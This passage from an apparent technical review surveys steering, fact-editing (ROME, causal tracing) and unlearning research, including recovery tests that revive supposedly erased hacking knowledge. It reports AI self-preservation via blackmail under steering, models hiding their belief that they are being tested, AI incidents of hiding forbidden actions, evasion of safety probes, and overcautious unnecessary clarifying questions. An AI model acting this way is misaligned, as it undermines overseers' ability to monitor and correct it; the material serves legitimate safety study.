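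The experiment is good evidence that the original 0% depended partly on something these directions represent. It doesn't show what the model was trying to do, because both explanations predict that suppressing its suspicion will increase misconduct. It also doesn't show that the model would misbehave in 8% of real situations. That figure is the worst result from several settings, and a vector that separates fiction from reality may also affect how the model reasons about consequences. The unsteered result is uncertain too, because a model that misbehaves in 3% of such scenarios would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 of them.

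It is also hard to check that steering has removed a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the model may only have stopped mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that could help. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions pointed to cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so, and the team supported this finding with independent methods. An auditor could use these descriptions alongside the model's own statements to check whether steering has worked.

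### When steering is meant as a fix

In an audit, steering only has to change one thing well enough to answer a question. Researchers can try several steering strengths, discard incoherent answers and remove the vector afterward. A developer who makes the same vector permanent has to accept its effects on every prompt, including those where the chosen strength is too weak or too strong. OpenAI describes steering with a single vector as something of a "blunt instrument", because strengths high enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short.

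Strong steering can also make a model do something it would not otherwise do. In May 2026, Anthropic tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone about an affair. Haiku normally recognizes this as a test and refuses. Steering toward one of the features made it blackmail the person, while steering toward the others had no effect. Activating that feature was therefore enough to cause blackmail in this scenario, but the result does not establish that desperation causes blackmail in models that do it without steering. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the feature is active in such a case and whether suppressing it prevents the blackmail.

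The fix can also leave other mechanisms that produce the behavior intact. Researchers found a direction that was sufficient to control refusal, but later work showed that other directions could control it too.

Steering is weakest as evidence for claim 3, that a capability is gone. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the model returns to its earlier behavior as soon as someone removes the added step, which anyone who runs an open model can do. Successful steering also doesn't guarantee that a weight edit aimed at the same behavior will work, and editing experiments have found cases where the edit fails.

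### How laboratories use these methods now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete proxy tasks, whose results should indicate progress on the larger problem. One reason for the change was its work on SAEs. The team had expected classifiers built from SAE features to handle unfamiliar inputs better, but they mostly did not, and results on unlearning were also poor.

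The audit of Sonnet 4.5 was the team's main example of the new approach. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), by the team's leader, emphasizes that simple steering did better there than more complex methods. The auditors needed a vector that changed the model's suspicion without wrecking its behavior, and they could get one without knowing the whole circuit.

One commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected that people can rarely explain in advance how an important breakthrough will be useful, so asking for near-term results may discourage the research that would matter most. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The first commenter is partly right about safety edits. A simple vector is enough to test whether suspicion affects a model's behavior, but choosing a permanent edit may require the detailed understanding that DeepMind's team no longer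 makes its main goal.

Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey names two priorities: monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. This monitoring has become more urgent because written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

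A direction can be good enough for monitoring but not for an edit, because monitoring only requires a reliable warning, even if the direction is one of several causes or not a cause at all. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A developer could respond by inspecting the data, without changing the feature. But the warning has to remain reliable when a model is under pressure to avoid triggering it. Henry notes that Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the training.

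The second priority, finding root causes, grew partly out of real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on people's computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of the situation influenced it. Steering can help them rerun the incident with one suspected factor suppressed, but that factor may have an earlier cause. In the misaligned GPT-4o models, the fine-tuning data activated the toxic persona feature, which helped produce the bad answers. Suppressing the feature would leave the same data in place for the next model.

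## Editing experiments: does the located site predict where an edit works?

Many researchers make lasting edits to a model with a method called locate-then-edit. They find the part of the model that a fact or behavior seems to depend on, then change the weights there. The method grew out of work on simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Facts are convenient because the right answer is known, and researchers can make the same edit at many sites and compare the results.

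### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact. They used causal tracing, a form of denoising that compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations.
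2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but set one activation back to its clean value, and the rest of the model runs as usual.

The effect of the restored activation is

indirect effect = p(Seattle, restored run) − p(Seattle, corrupted run)

If the probability of "Seattle" is 5% in the corrupted run and 35% after the restoration, the indirect effect is 30 points.

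Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15 and the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example, or a piece of it). Last-layer activations at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs had a much larger peak effect than attention outputs (6.6 points against 1.6).

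Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

To test the proposal, the team built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix W in one MLP. ROME treats this matrix as a memory. A vector k, the key, stands for the subject, and the output v = Wk, the value, stands for what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works in three steps:

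1. It runs short texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the vectors that reach W at the last token. The average is the key k\*.
2. It searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris" when v\* replaces the MLP's output. The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else.
3. It changes W so that k\* now produces v\*.

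The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. For k\* the added term is exactly v\* − Wk\*, so the output becomes v\*. Any other key k gets a share of the same change:

share = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

If we ignore C, this is the overlap between the two keys. With k\* = (2, 0), a key of (0, 3) has a share of 0 and is unaffected, while a key of (1, 3) has a share of 2/4, so that subject receives half of the change. Including C reduces these unintended changes by keeping the edit away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily.

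In tests on 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% when the question was paraphrased. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%, although Meng and colleagues warn that this measure is insensitive because damage is most likely in closely related subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 99.6% on the original questions and 82.1% on paraphrases, so a high success rate alone does not show that an edit targeted the right mechanism. To test whether the location matters, researchers have to compare the same edit at different locations.

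### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made that comparison in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model knew, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it with a false one at nine different layers in turn. They measured success by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

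rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises the probability from 2% to 99% scores 0.97/0.98, or 0.99.

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, edits to layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing places in that layer. ROME edits layer 6 by default in this model, a choice based on tracing results averaged over many facts. For a substantial share of individual facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

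Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores could be explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. Layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

These figures need some care because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Scores varied little among successful edits, which left little for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the low scores for edits to the last layer.

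The team's further experiments largely answer this concern. They looked for an editing task that resembled tracing more closely, and tried four:

| Task | What the edit should do |
|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make the model give the right answer even when the subject is noisy |

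These edits used ROME, its successor MEMIT, which spreads a change over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average. Adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation remained unexplained. The largest gains came in fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

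Fact erasure is the experiment that most resembles a safety edit, and knowing where tracing had located a fact barely helped to erase it. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations. They studied only short factual prompts and edits to MLPs, and they caution that larger models and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

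Tracing was still informative on average. It pointed to early and middle MLPs and to the subject's last token, and ROME works better at that token than at others. But tracing didn't help in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Why an edit can work away from the located site

An edit can work outside the layers where tracing locates a fact. Suppose a model completes "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain" because layers 16 to 20 together add 8 to that word's score. Restoring those layers in a corrupted run brings "Spain" back, so tracing locates the fact there. An engineer then edits layer 6 so that it adds 12 to the score for "Sweden". The model answers "Sweden", by 12 to 8, even though layers 16 to 20 still add 8 to "Spain". An edit at layer 6 could also work indirectly, by changing the residual stream so that later layers retrieve facts about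 a Swedish university.

Causal tracing finds places where restoring information is enough to recover an answer. An edit can work anywhere it can outweigh or redirect the rest of the computation, and a model may have many such places. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that accumulates over five or ten others.

They consider their own explanation incomplete. Later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and research they cite found that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model. If layers are so specialized, it is odd that one layer can take over facts stored in another. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, citing a different study in which exchanging layers changed a model's behavior very little.

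In the example, an override is enough to make the model say "Sweden" but not to remove the original fact, because layers 16 to 20 still add 8 to "Spain".

### The same comparison in diffusion models

Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, but the layers with the strongest average tracing effects could still be the best ones to edit. Park and Jo (2026) tested this in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right.

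In LLaDA and Dream, two such models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, tracing located the same site as in ordinary models, the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Park and Jo then moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared edit success with the tracing effect at each position. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where 1 means that both put the windows in the same order and a value near 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

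In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working across a much wider range of layers. Faulty tracing probably doesn't explain this difference, because an ablation method and a gradient-based method ranked Dream's layers almost exactly as tracing did. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages over many facts and doesn't show whether tracing one fact helps to edit that fact.

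Park and Jo therefore chose every model's editing layers by testing them. They were right to choose token positions the same way. In DiffuGPT-m, a much smaller diffusion model, tracing effects were strongest at the subject's first token, but edits succeeded only 62% of the time there, compared with 91% at the last token.

Even at a good site, edits to LLaDA were less reliable when the new answer was longer than one token. They succeeded for 92% of one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers. In Llama 3, an ordinary model of similar size, success on the same facts fell only from 98% to 89%. LLaDA did worse on longer answers because Park and Jo had searched for the new value v\* while the whole answer was blank, but LLaDA fills in one token and then reads its own partial answer as it writes. When Park and Jo revealed one correct token of an answer that the edited model had been predicting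 correctly, at least one of the remaining predictions went wrong in 33% to 53% of cases.

Computing v\* with both blank and partly filled answers raised success on four-token answers from 27% to 73%, with the same layers edited. A longer search with blank answers alone reached only 39%. The problem had not shown up on the standard benchmark because nearly all its answers are single tokens. A safety edit could fail similarly if engineers tune it on the first word of a refusal and the model then has to continue for several paragraphs.

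### Edits at random attention heads

If an edit can work at many sites, its success at one is weak evidence that the behavior depends on that site. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a published method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, picks the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a "truthful" direction to each.

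When Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads, the edits did much worse than those at the located heads and often had no noticeable effect. This initially suggested that the located heads were special, but the method takes its directions from the same activations it uses to rank the heads. In a head with low probe accuracy, the difference between the average true and false activations may be mostly noise, so adding it would achieve little even if a better edit there could make the model truthful.

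They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. For one layer, the edited residual stream is

r′ = r + (a·o)Wb

where r is the unedited stream after that layer's attention part, o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and W writes those outputs to the stream. Training sets a, which determines how strongly the edit acts on a given prompt, and b, which determines what it adds. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch let b be nonzero only for those heads.

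Trained edits to the 16 located heads worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads' output weights, but edits to random sets of heads often worked just as well. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched full fine-tuning, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. If that sample is representative, roughly 200 of the model's heads would each match full fine-tuning, although 24 is too few for a precise estimate.

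In an edit "at one head", the vector a can still read from all 32 heads in the layer. The experiment therefore shows that many heads are adequate places to write a correction, but not that each of them contains the information needed to decide when to apply it.

Location also made some difference. Most of the single heads did not match full fine-tuning, and the located heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The probes were a useful guide when the edit was limited to adding a simple direction. But Wang and Veitch are right that a successful edit can't validate the choice of site unless edits of the same quality fail elsewhere.

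### Localized unlearning

Unlearning methods often train only the weights that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge, in the hope of sparing everything else. In controlled experiments, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one particular set of weights.

One could reply that the knowledge does have a definite location, but current methods are bad at finding it. This is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows the true location. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one localization method to grade another only measures whether the two agree. Its solution is to choose which weights will store certain information before the model sees it, so that researchers have a known location to compare against.

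*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with a planted site. The researchers could identify the site accurately, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. In their other comparisons, the best choice of weights depended on the unlearning objective and the kind of fact. Poor localization can't explain the planted result, so this result is a strong answer to the reply above. However, a model may store planted knowledge differently from knowledge it learned in ordinary training. The paper concludes that localization is not enough to decide which weights to change, not that it is useless.

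Restricting an edit to selected weights can still be worthwhile. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025) select weights that are critical for the examples to be forgotten, then fine-tune only those weights on the data to be kept. Their method balanced unlearning and accuracy better than earlier ones. This is compatible with the findings of Lee and colleagues, since other sets of weights could also work well.

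### From successful steering to a failed weight edit

Most of these experiments concern facts, but *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied the habit of asking unnecessary questions. A model received a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items, and could either act or ask for clarification. The tests came in pairs that used the same request with different lists. The model should act when only one item fitted and ask when the request was ambiguous.

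Four of the five models asked on more than 80% of the clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, asked on about 36%. The team had considered thirteen model families, but the other eight almost always asked, almost never asked, or could not follow the reply format.

To find a site, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the model was about to ask. They then set the activation's component along the probe's direction at the last token before the reply. Suppose this component averages 6 when a model asks and 2 when it acts. The milder dose sets it to 2, and the stronger dose goes the same distance further, to −2. At the stronger dose, the model switched from asking to acting on 72% to 100% of new clear requests, depending on the model. At the milder dose, Phi-4 switched on 75% of them, but the other four models switched on only 12% to 20%. In most of the models, then, the edit usually worked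 only when it set the component well past its average for acting.

Random directions had no effect at the chosen sites, but the team tested them only at the milder dose. Activations for asking and acting also hardly differ along a random direction, so the edit barely moves the activation. In Gemma, a direction built from instructions to always or never ask switched all 76 test cases at the milder dose, while the probe's direction switched 9. Edits at these sites can control the decision, but the probe's direction may not be what normally controls it.

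Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the correction permanent. They trained two edits per model on the same examples, one confined to a band of layers around the located site and one spread over all layers. To pass, an edit had to at least halve both the number of times a simulated overseer intervened and a combined measure of the overseer's workload. The edited model could lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

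| Model | Switched by steering (stronger dose) | Localized edit: runs passed | All-layer edit: runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The localized edit passed every time only in Qwen, where the all-layer edit failed every time because it removed too many legitimate questions. In Gemma, the localized edit made the model act on every request, including all 100 ambiguous ones. In Mistral-Nemo, it removed between 51 and 92 legitimate questions, and in OLMo between 12 and 15.

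Part of the explanation is that the weight edit had to meet a stricter requirement. The steering test only measured whether the model would act on clear requests, while the edit also had to leave it asking about ambiguous ones. A weight edit has no separate check for this unless training creates one. When the team used steering as a working system in Qwen, they added a check, so that the system steered only if one probe classified the request as clear and another predicted that the model would ask a question. Failures fell from between 86 and 95 per 200 tests to between 16 and 24, and only two to four legitimate questions were lost.

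Fitting the corrections without making the model act indiscriminately seems to require editing many layers. In Gemma, an edit to three layers could not fit the corrections, and edits to between 8 and 12 layers fitted them but made the model act indiscriminately. Only an edit to 18 of the 26 layers avoided both problems. In Qwen, editing 8 of the 36 layers was enough, and nobody knows why it needed so many fewer.

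### Two failed predictions

After the first two models, Zavattari and colleagues looked for a measurement they could use to predict whether a localized edit would work. In Qwen, the direction for asking was nearly perpendicular to the direction built from the always-ask and never-ask instructions, with a cosine of about 0.12. In Gemma, the cosine was about 0.52. They wrote down the rule that localized edits should succeed where the two directions are separate and fail where they overlap.

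OLMo had the lowest cosine, 0.07, so the rule predicted that the localized edit would pass and the all-layer edit would fail. Instead, the localized edit failed and the all-layer edit passed. The team then noticed that OLMo's site was about halfway through the model, while Qwen's and Gemma's were about four fifths of the way through. Perhaps OLMo's later layers could undo more of the edit. The team wrote a second rule based on depth and tested both rules on the next two models.

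Both rules correctly predicted failure in Mistral-Nemo. They disagreed in Phi-4, where the first predicted that the localized edit would pass and the second predicted that it would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run, the edit lost only 9, which was within the limit, but it reduced the overseer's workload by 28% instead of the required 50%, so both rules were wrong. The team then stopped because it had agreed beforehand not to keep fitting new rules to the same few models.

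The case against the first rule is solid because the OLMo result held in all three runs, but the case against the depth rule is weaker. In Phi-4's second run, the localized edit made the model fail 11 legitimate questions, as the depth rule predicted, but in the third run it passed every test. Results this variable from one model can't settle whether depth matters. The workload measure also makes Phi-4 look worse than it was, since most of its overseer's workload came from watching, and the localized edit removed between 61% and 91% of its actual failures.

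The study used only a small artificial task, so the pass rates may not hold for other behaviors. It is still the clearest evidence that steering can work reliably at a site where a weight edit does not.

The team had planned to study a different failure, in which agents asked a question, received the answer and asked it again. The failure disappeared in both models they checked once the prompt included the agent's earlier question. The cause was in the software around the model, so editing the weights would have targeted the wrong thing.

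### Aiming at the mechanism that looks up a fact

The best evidence for localization comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing. In their own experiments, edits guided by tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes did worse. They argue that this happens because these methods choose which parts to edit by their effect on the output.

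Earlier research had divided the recall of a fact into stages. When a model recalls an athlete's sport, for example, some MLPs look it up and add it to the residual stream at the position of the athlete's name. Attention heads and later MLPs then extract it and turn it into an answer. The extraction components have a strong, direct effect on the output, so a method that ranks components by that effect will tend to select them even though they don't store the fact.

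Suppose one set of parts extracts "basketball" to complete a sentence, and another set extracts it to choose between options A and B. Editing the first set changes the completed sentence, but the model still picks the right option. Editing the lookup MLPs changes both answers, because the two sets no longer receive "basketball".

Guo and colleagues tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup layers for sports, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For a more varied set of facts, they used patching to find the parts that write the answer, and then the MLPs that influence the answer through those parts. They fine-tuned each model to give false answers for 16 or 64 facts, changing only the selected parts, and gave nearly all the methods the same number of weights to change.

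All the edits trained the model to complete sentences such as "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". When the researchers asked about the edited athletes in a multiple-choice format instead, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful degree, outperforming the other methods by more than 40 percentage points. These edits were also harder to undo. When the researchers retrained the edited model on half of the original answers and tested it on the other half, it recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts, compared with as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

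Probe results were consistent with the multiple-choice result: after edits guided by output effects, probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers. This is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice result, because the team had used similar probes to choose the lookup layers, and editing those layers was bound to disturb what such probes measure. Editing random MLPs did not produce the same benefits, so the advantage doesn't come simply from editing MLPs.

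Most methods did about equally well when the team changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once, so the advantage was not universal. The difference in relearning also comes from a single task, because in the others the models relearned either too easily or not at all, regardless of which parts the team had edited.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Some of the disagreement between Hase and Guo comes from what they counted as success. Edits at many sites can easily make a model give a new answer to a familiar kind of prompt, so the choice of site hardly matters for that test. Hase and colleagues tested paraphrases, but these kept the subject's exact wording and still asked the model to complete a sentence. When Guo and colleagues changed the format of the question, the choice of site made a large difference. Location may therefore matter less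 for whether an edit works on familiar prompts than for whether it generalizes to inputs unlike those used to make it, which is claim 2. The located heads' multiple-choice advantage in Alpaca also supports this, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

How a site is located also affects whether it predicts where an edit works. Causal tracing ranks activations by how well they restore an answer. Guo and colleagues instead used an account of what each stage does to predict which edit would reach every route to the answer. That approach requires researchers to have already worked out the behavior's stages, which they have done for recalling which sport an athlete plays but not for most dangerous behaviors.

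For some behaviors, correcting the stored information might not help. Probing showed that four of the five models that asked unnecessary questions correctly represented the request as clear. The researchers also altered this representation in two of those four, which changed almost none of the decisions. The fault lay in how the models used the information to decide, so editing the information would not have fixed it. A model that gives dangerous advice despite representing it as dangerous could have the same kind of fault.

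An edit also has to suit the conditions in which it will operate. Park and Jo fixed failing edits at the same site by computing them on partly written answers. In Gemma, a failing edit worked once it covered more layers, because the model needed more adjustable layers to distinguish clear requests from ambiguous ones. In both cases the located site was a reasonable place to intervene, and the edit failed for another reason.

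No existing theory explains why edits work over such a wide range of layers in Dream, or why confining an edit to the located layers helped Qwen and harmed OLMo. It is also unclear why knowing a planted storage site did not help in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, although targeting the lookup layers helped Guo and colleagues. Until someone can predict these outcomes, an engineer has to treat a located site as one candidate among several. The practical course is to try the edit in a copy of the model at each candidate site, at a few random sites, and across all layers, then compare the results on prompts in formats not used to choose the site or train the edit.

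## Recovery tests: was the capability removed or only suppressed?

An edit can work in every format tested and still leave the knowledge in the weights, so a low score can't establish claim 3, that the capability is gone. This problem comes up most often with unlearning, in which developers train or edit a finished model to remove chosen knowledge or abilities.

### One score, two explanations

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions about hacking correctly before unlearning and 26% after, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop could occur because the weights that stored the answers no longer hold them, or because those weights are intact but another part of the network corrupts the answer before it reaches the output.

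A recovery test tries to bring the capability back without teaching it again. The tester might reword the questions, undo a small part of the edit, or train the model on related material that doesn't contain the answers. If the model then gives the answers, they must still have been in it after the edit, so the edit had only suppressed them.

The test needs a comparison, because models can guess and because retraining can teach. The best comparison is a model that never learned the material and goes through the same test. We can then calculate

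hidden share = (recovered score − never-taught score) / (original score − never-taught score)

If the unlearned model recovers to 70% and the never-taught model reaches 30%, the hidden share is 40/50, or 80%. If the never-taught model also reaches 70%, the hidden share is 0, because both models learned the answers during the test. The rapid return of place names in pruned language models was hard to interpret because the researchers had retrained the models on the same task, so the models may have relearned the names.

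A failed recovery test is weaker evidence than a successful one. It shows that one method didn't bring the answers back, and a different method still might.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell whether a retrained model is recovering old information or learning it again. They retrained an unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have unlearned, then tested it on others that could not be inferred from the first group. If the model's answers about the second group improve, it must still have had that information.

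They evaluated several common unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text worse, and training on false facts. For knowledge from pretraining (the long initial phase in which a model learns from general text), their test recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, for every method.

That figure can overstate the recovery a little, because part of any multiple-choice score comes from guessing. If a model originally scored 60% on four-option questions, recovering 88% of that score would bring it to 52.8%. Guessing alone would score 25%, and the model would have regained 27.8 of its original 35 points above that. That is about 79%, so most of the knowledge would still have been there.

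The 88% applies only where the unlearning left the model good at other tasks, since a developer can always destroy knowledge by damaging the whole model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model too much. Where the knowledge was recoverable, putting more emphasis on keywords in the prompt was enough to bring it back. One of the six methods, the task vector, overtrains the model on the text to be forgotten, then moves the original weights equally far in the opposite direction. If overtraining raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.7, the method sets it to 0.3, even if other tasks depend on that weight.

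Most real knowledge is less independent than the facts Deeb and Roger chose. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) finds that related knowledge can let a model infer a fact that seems erased, even when the model isn't confident of the related knowledge. For example, a model that has lost a politician's nationality might work it out from the parliament she sat in. A user gets the answer whether the model recalls it or infers it, so the developer should count this as a failure. But a correct answer doesn't show that the original fact is still stored.

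### A method that mostly adds noise

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is one of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. RMU trains the model to minimize

loss = ‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)‖²

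Here h is the activation at one layer of the model being trained, h₀ is the original model's activation at the same layer, and ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector. The first term pushes the activation on hazardous text toward c·u, where u is a random direction and c sets how far to push. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to the original model's, and α sets the weight of this term.

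Later layers cannot use c·u, so the model answers hazardous questions badly. But the loss does not require removing the facts from the weights that store them. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai reported in 2024 that RMU works largely by adding noise to the residual stream in hazardous contexts. This could explain why Deeb and Roger recovered so much.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap examined 23 publicly available models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. They compared each model's neurons with those of the version before unlearning, so they could see how the training had lowered the score and whether the knowledge was still there.

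新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes two ways of scoring the models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. In the usual method, the model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the models got only about 25% right. The other method leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer. If, for example, the right answer gets a probability of 0.03 and the others get 0.01 or less, the model still favors the right answer, even if it picks letters at random.

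In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. The researchers found two ways the knowledge had been hidden.

In some models, the unlearning had created something like a backdoor, a hidden response that a trigger sets off. The trigger was text about cybersecurity, which disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual letter test worked this way.

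Two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's activations in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing only this shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%. If the unlearning had erased the facts, the models would still have been guessing after the shift was removed. A model can therefore do poorly on both ways of scoring and still have the knowledge, so we can't assume that the other nine of the 23 models had forgotten it.

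Four other methods, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, instead blocked the answer near the output. The right answer seemed to form about halfway through the layers, and later layers then suppressed it. Training had raised the activity of a group of neurons that respond to all kinds of text to 3 to 50 times its earlier level, and to hundreds of times that level in TAR. In several of the models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

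Removing even one fact usually takes more neurons than that. In the companion experiments on ordinary knowledge, Shone and Dunlap removed 15 of the 18 facts they tried, and each removal required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. After they changed the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When a few dozen neurons control the answers to many unrelated questions, they are more likely to switch those answers on or off than to store them.

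The evidence that these models kept their knowledge is strong, but it comes from one subject and from multiple-choice questions. A model not trained on cybersecurity would rank the right answer first on about a quarter of the questions by chance, and on more if the wording hinted at some answers. "Most" could also mean anything from just over half to nearly all. Recognizing the right answer among four is easier than explaining it, let alone carrying out an attack.

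### Questions about authors who don't exist

Researchers who test a model on real knowledge can't control what it learned in the first place. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* by using TOFU, a dataset with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

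One study compared six unlearning methods on Forget Quality, which measures how closely a model's behavior on the authors it was meant to forget matches that of a model trained only on the remaining authors. Higher scores mean a closer match. Two of the methods leave the weights alone and add material to the prompt, and they scored no better than 0.006 when the model had to forget 20 authors. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, which all train the model to avoid the unwanted answers, scored between 0.919 and 0.999 throughout. RMU was less consistent.

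The team then ran a recovery test on RMU and these three methods, using the 40 questions about two authors the models were meant to forget. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles and tried again when an attempt failed. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and the team counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

| Method | Forget Quality | Responses that leaked |
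|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |

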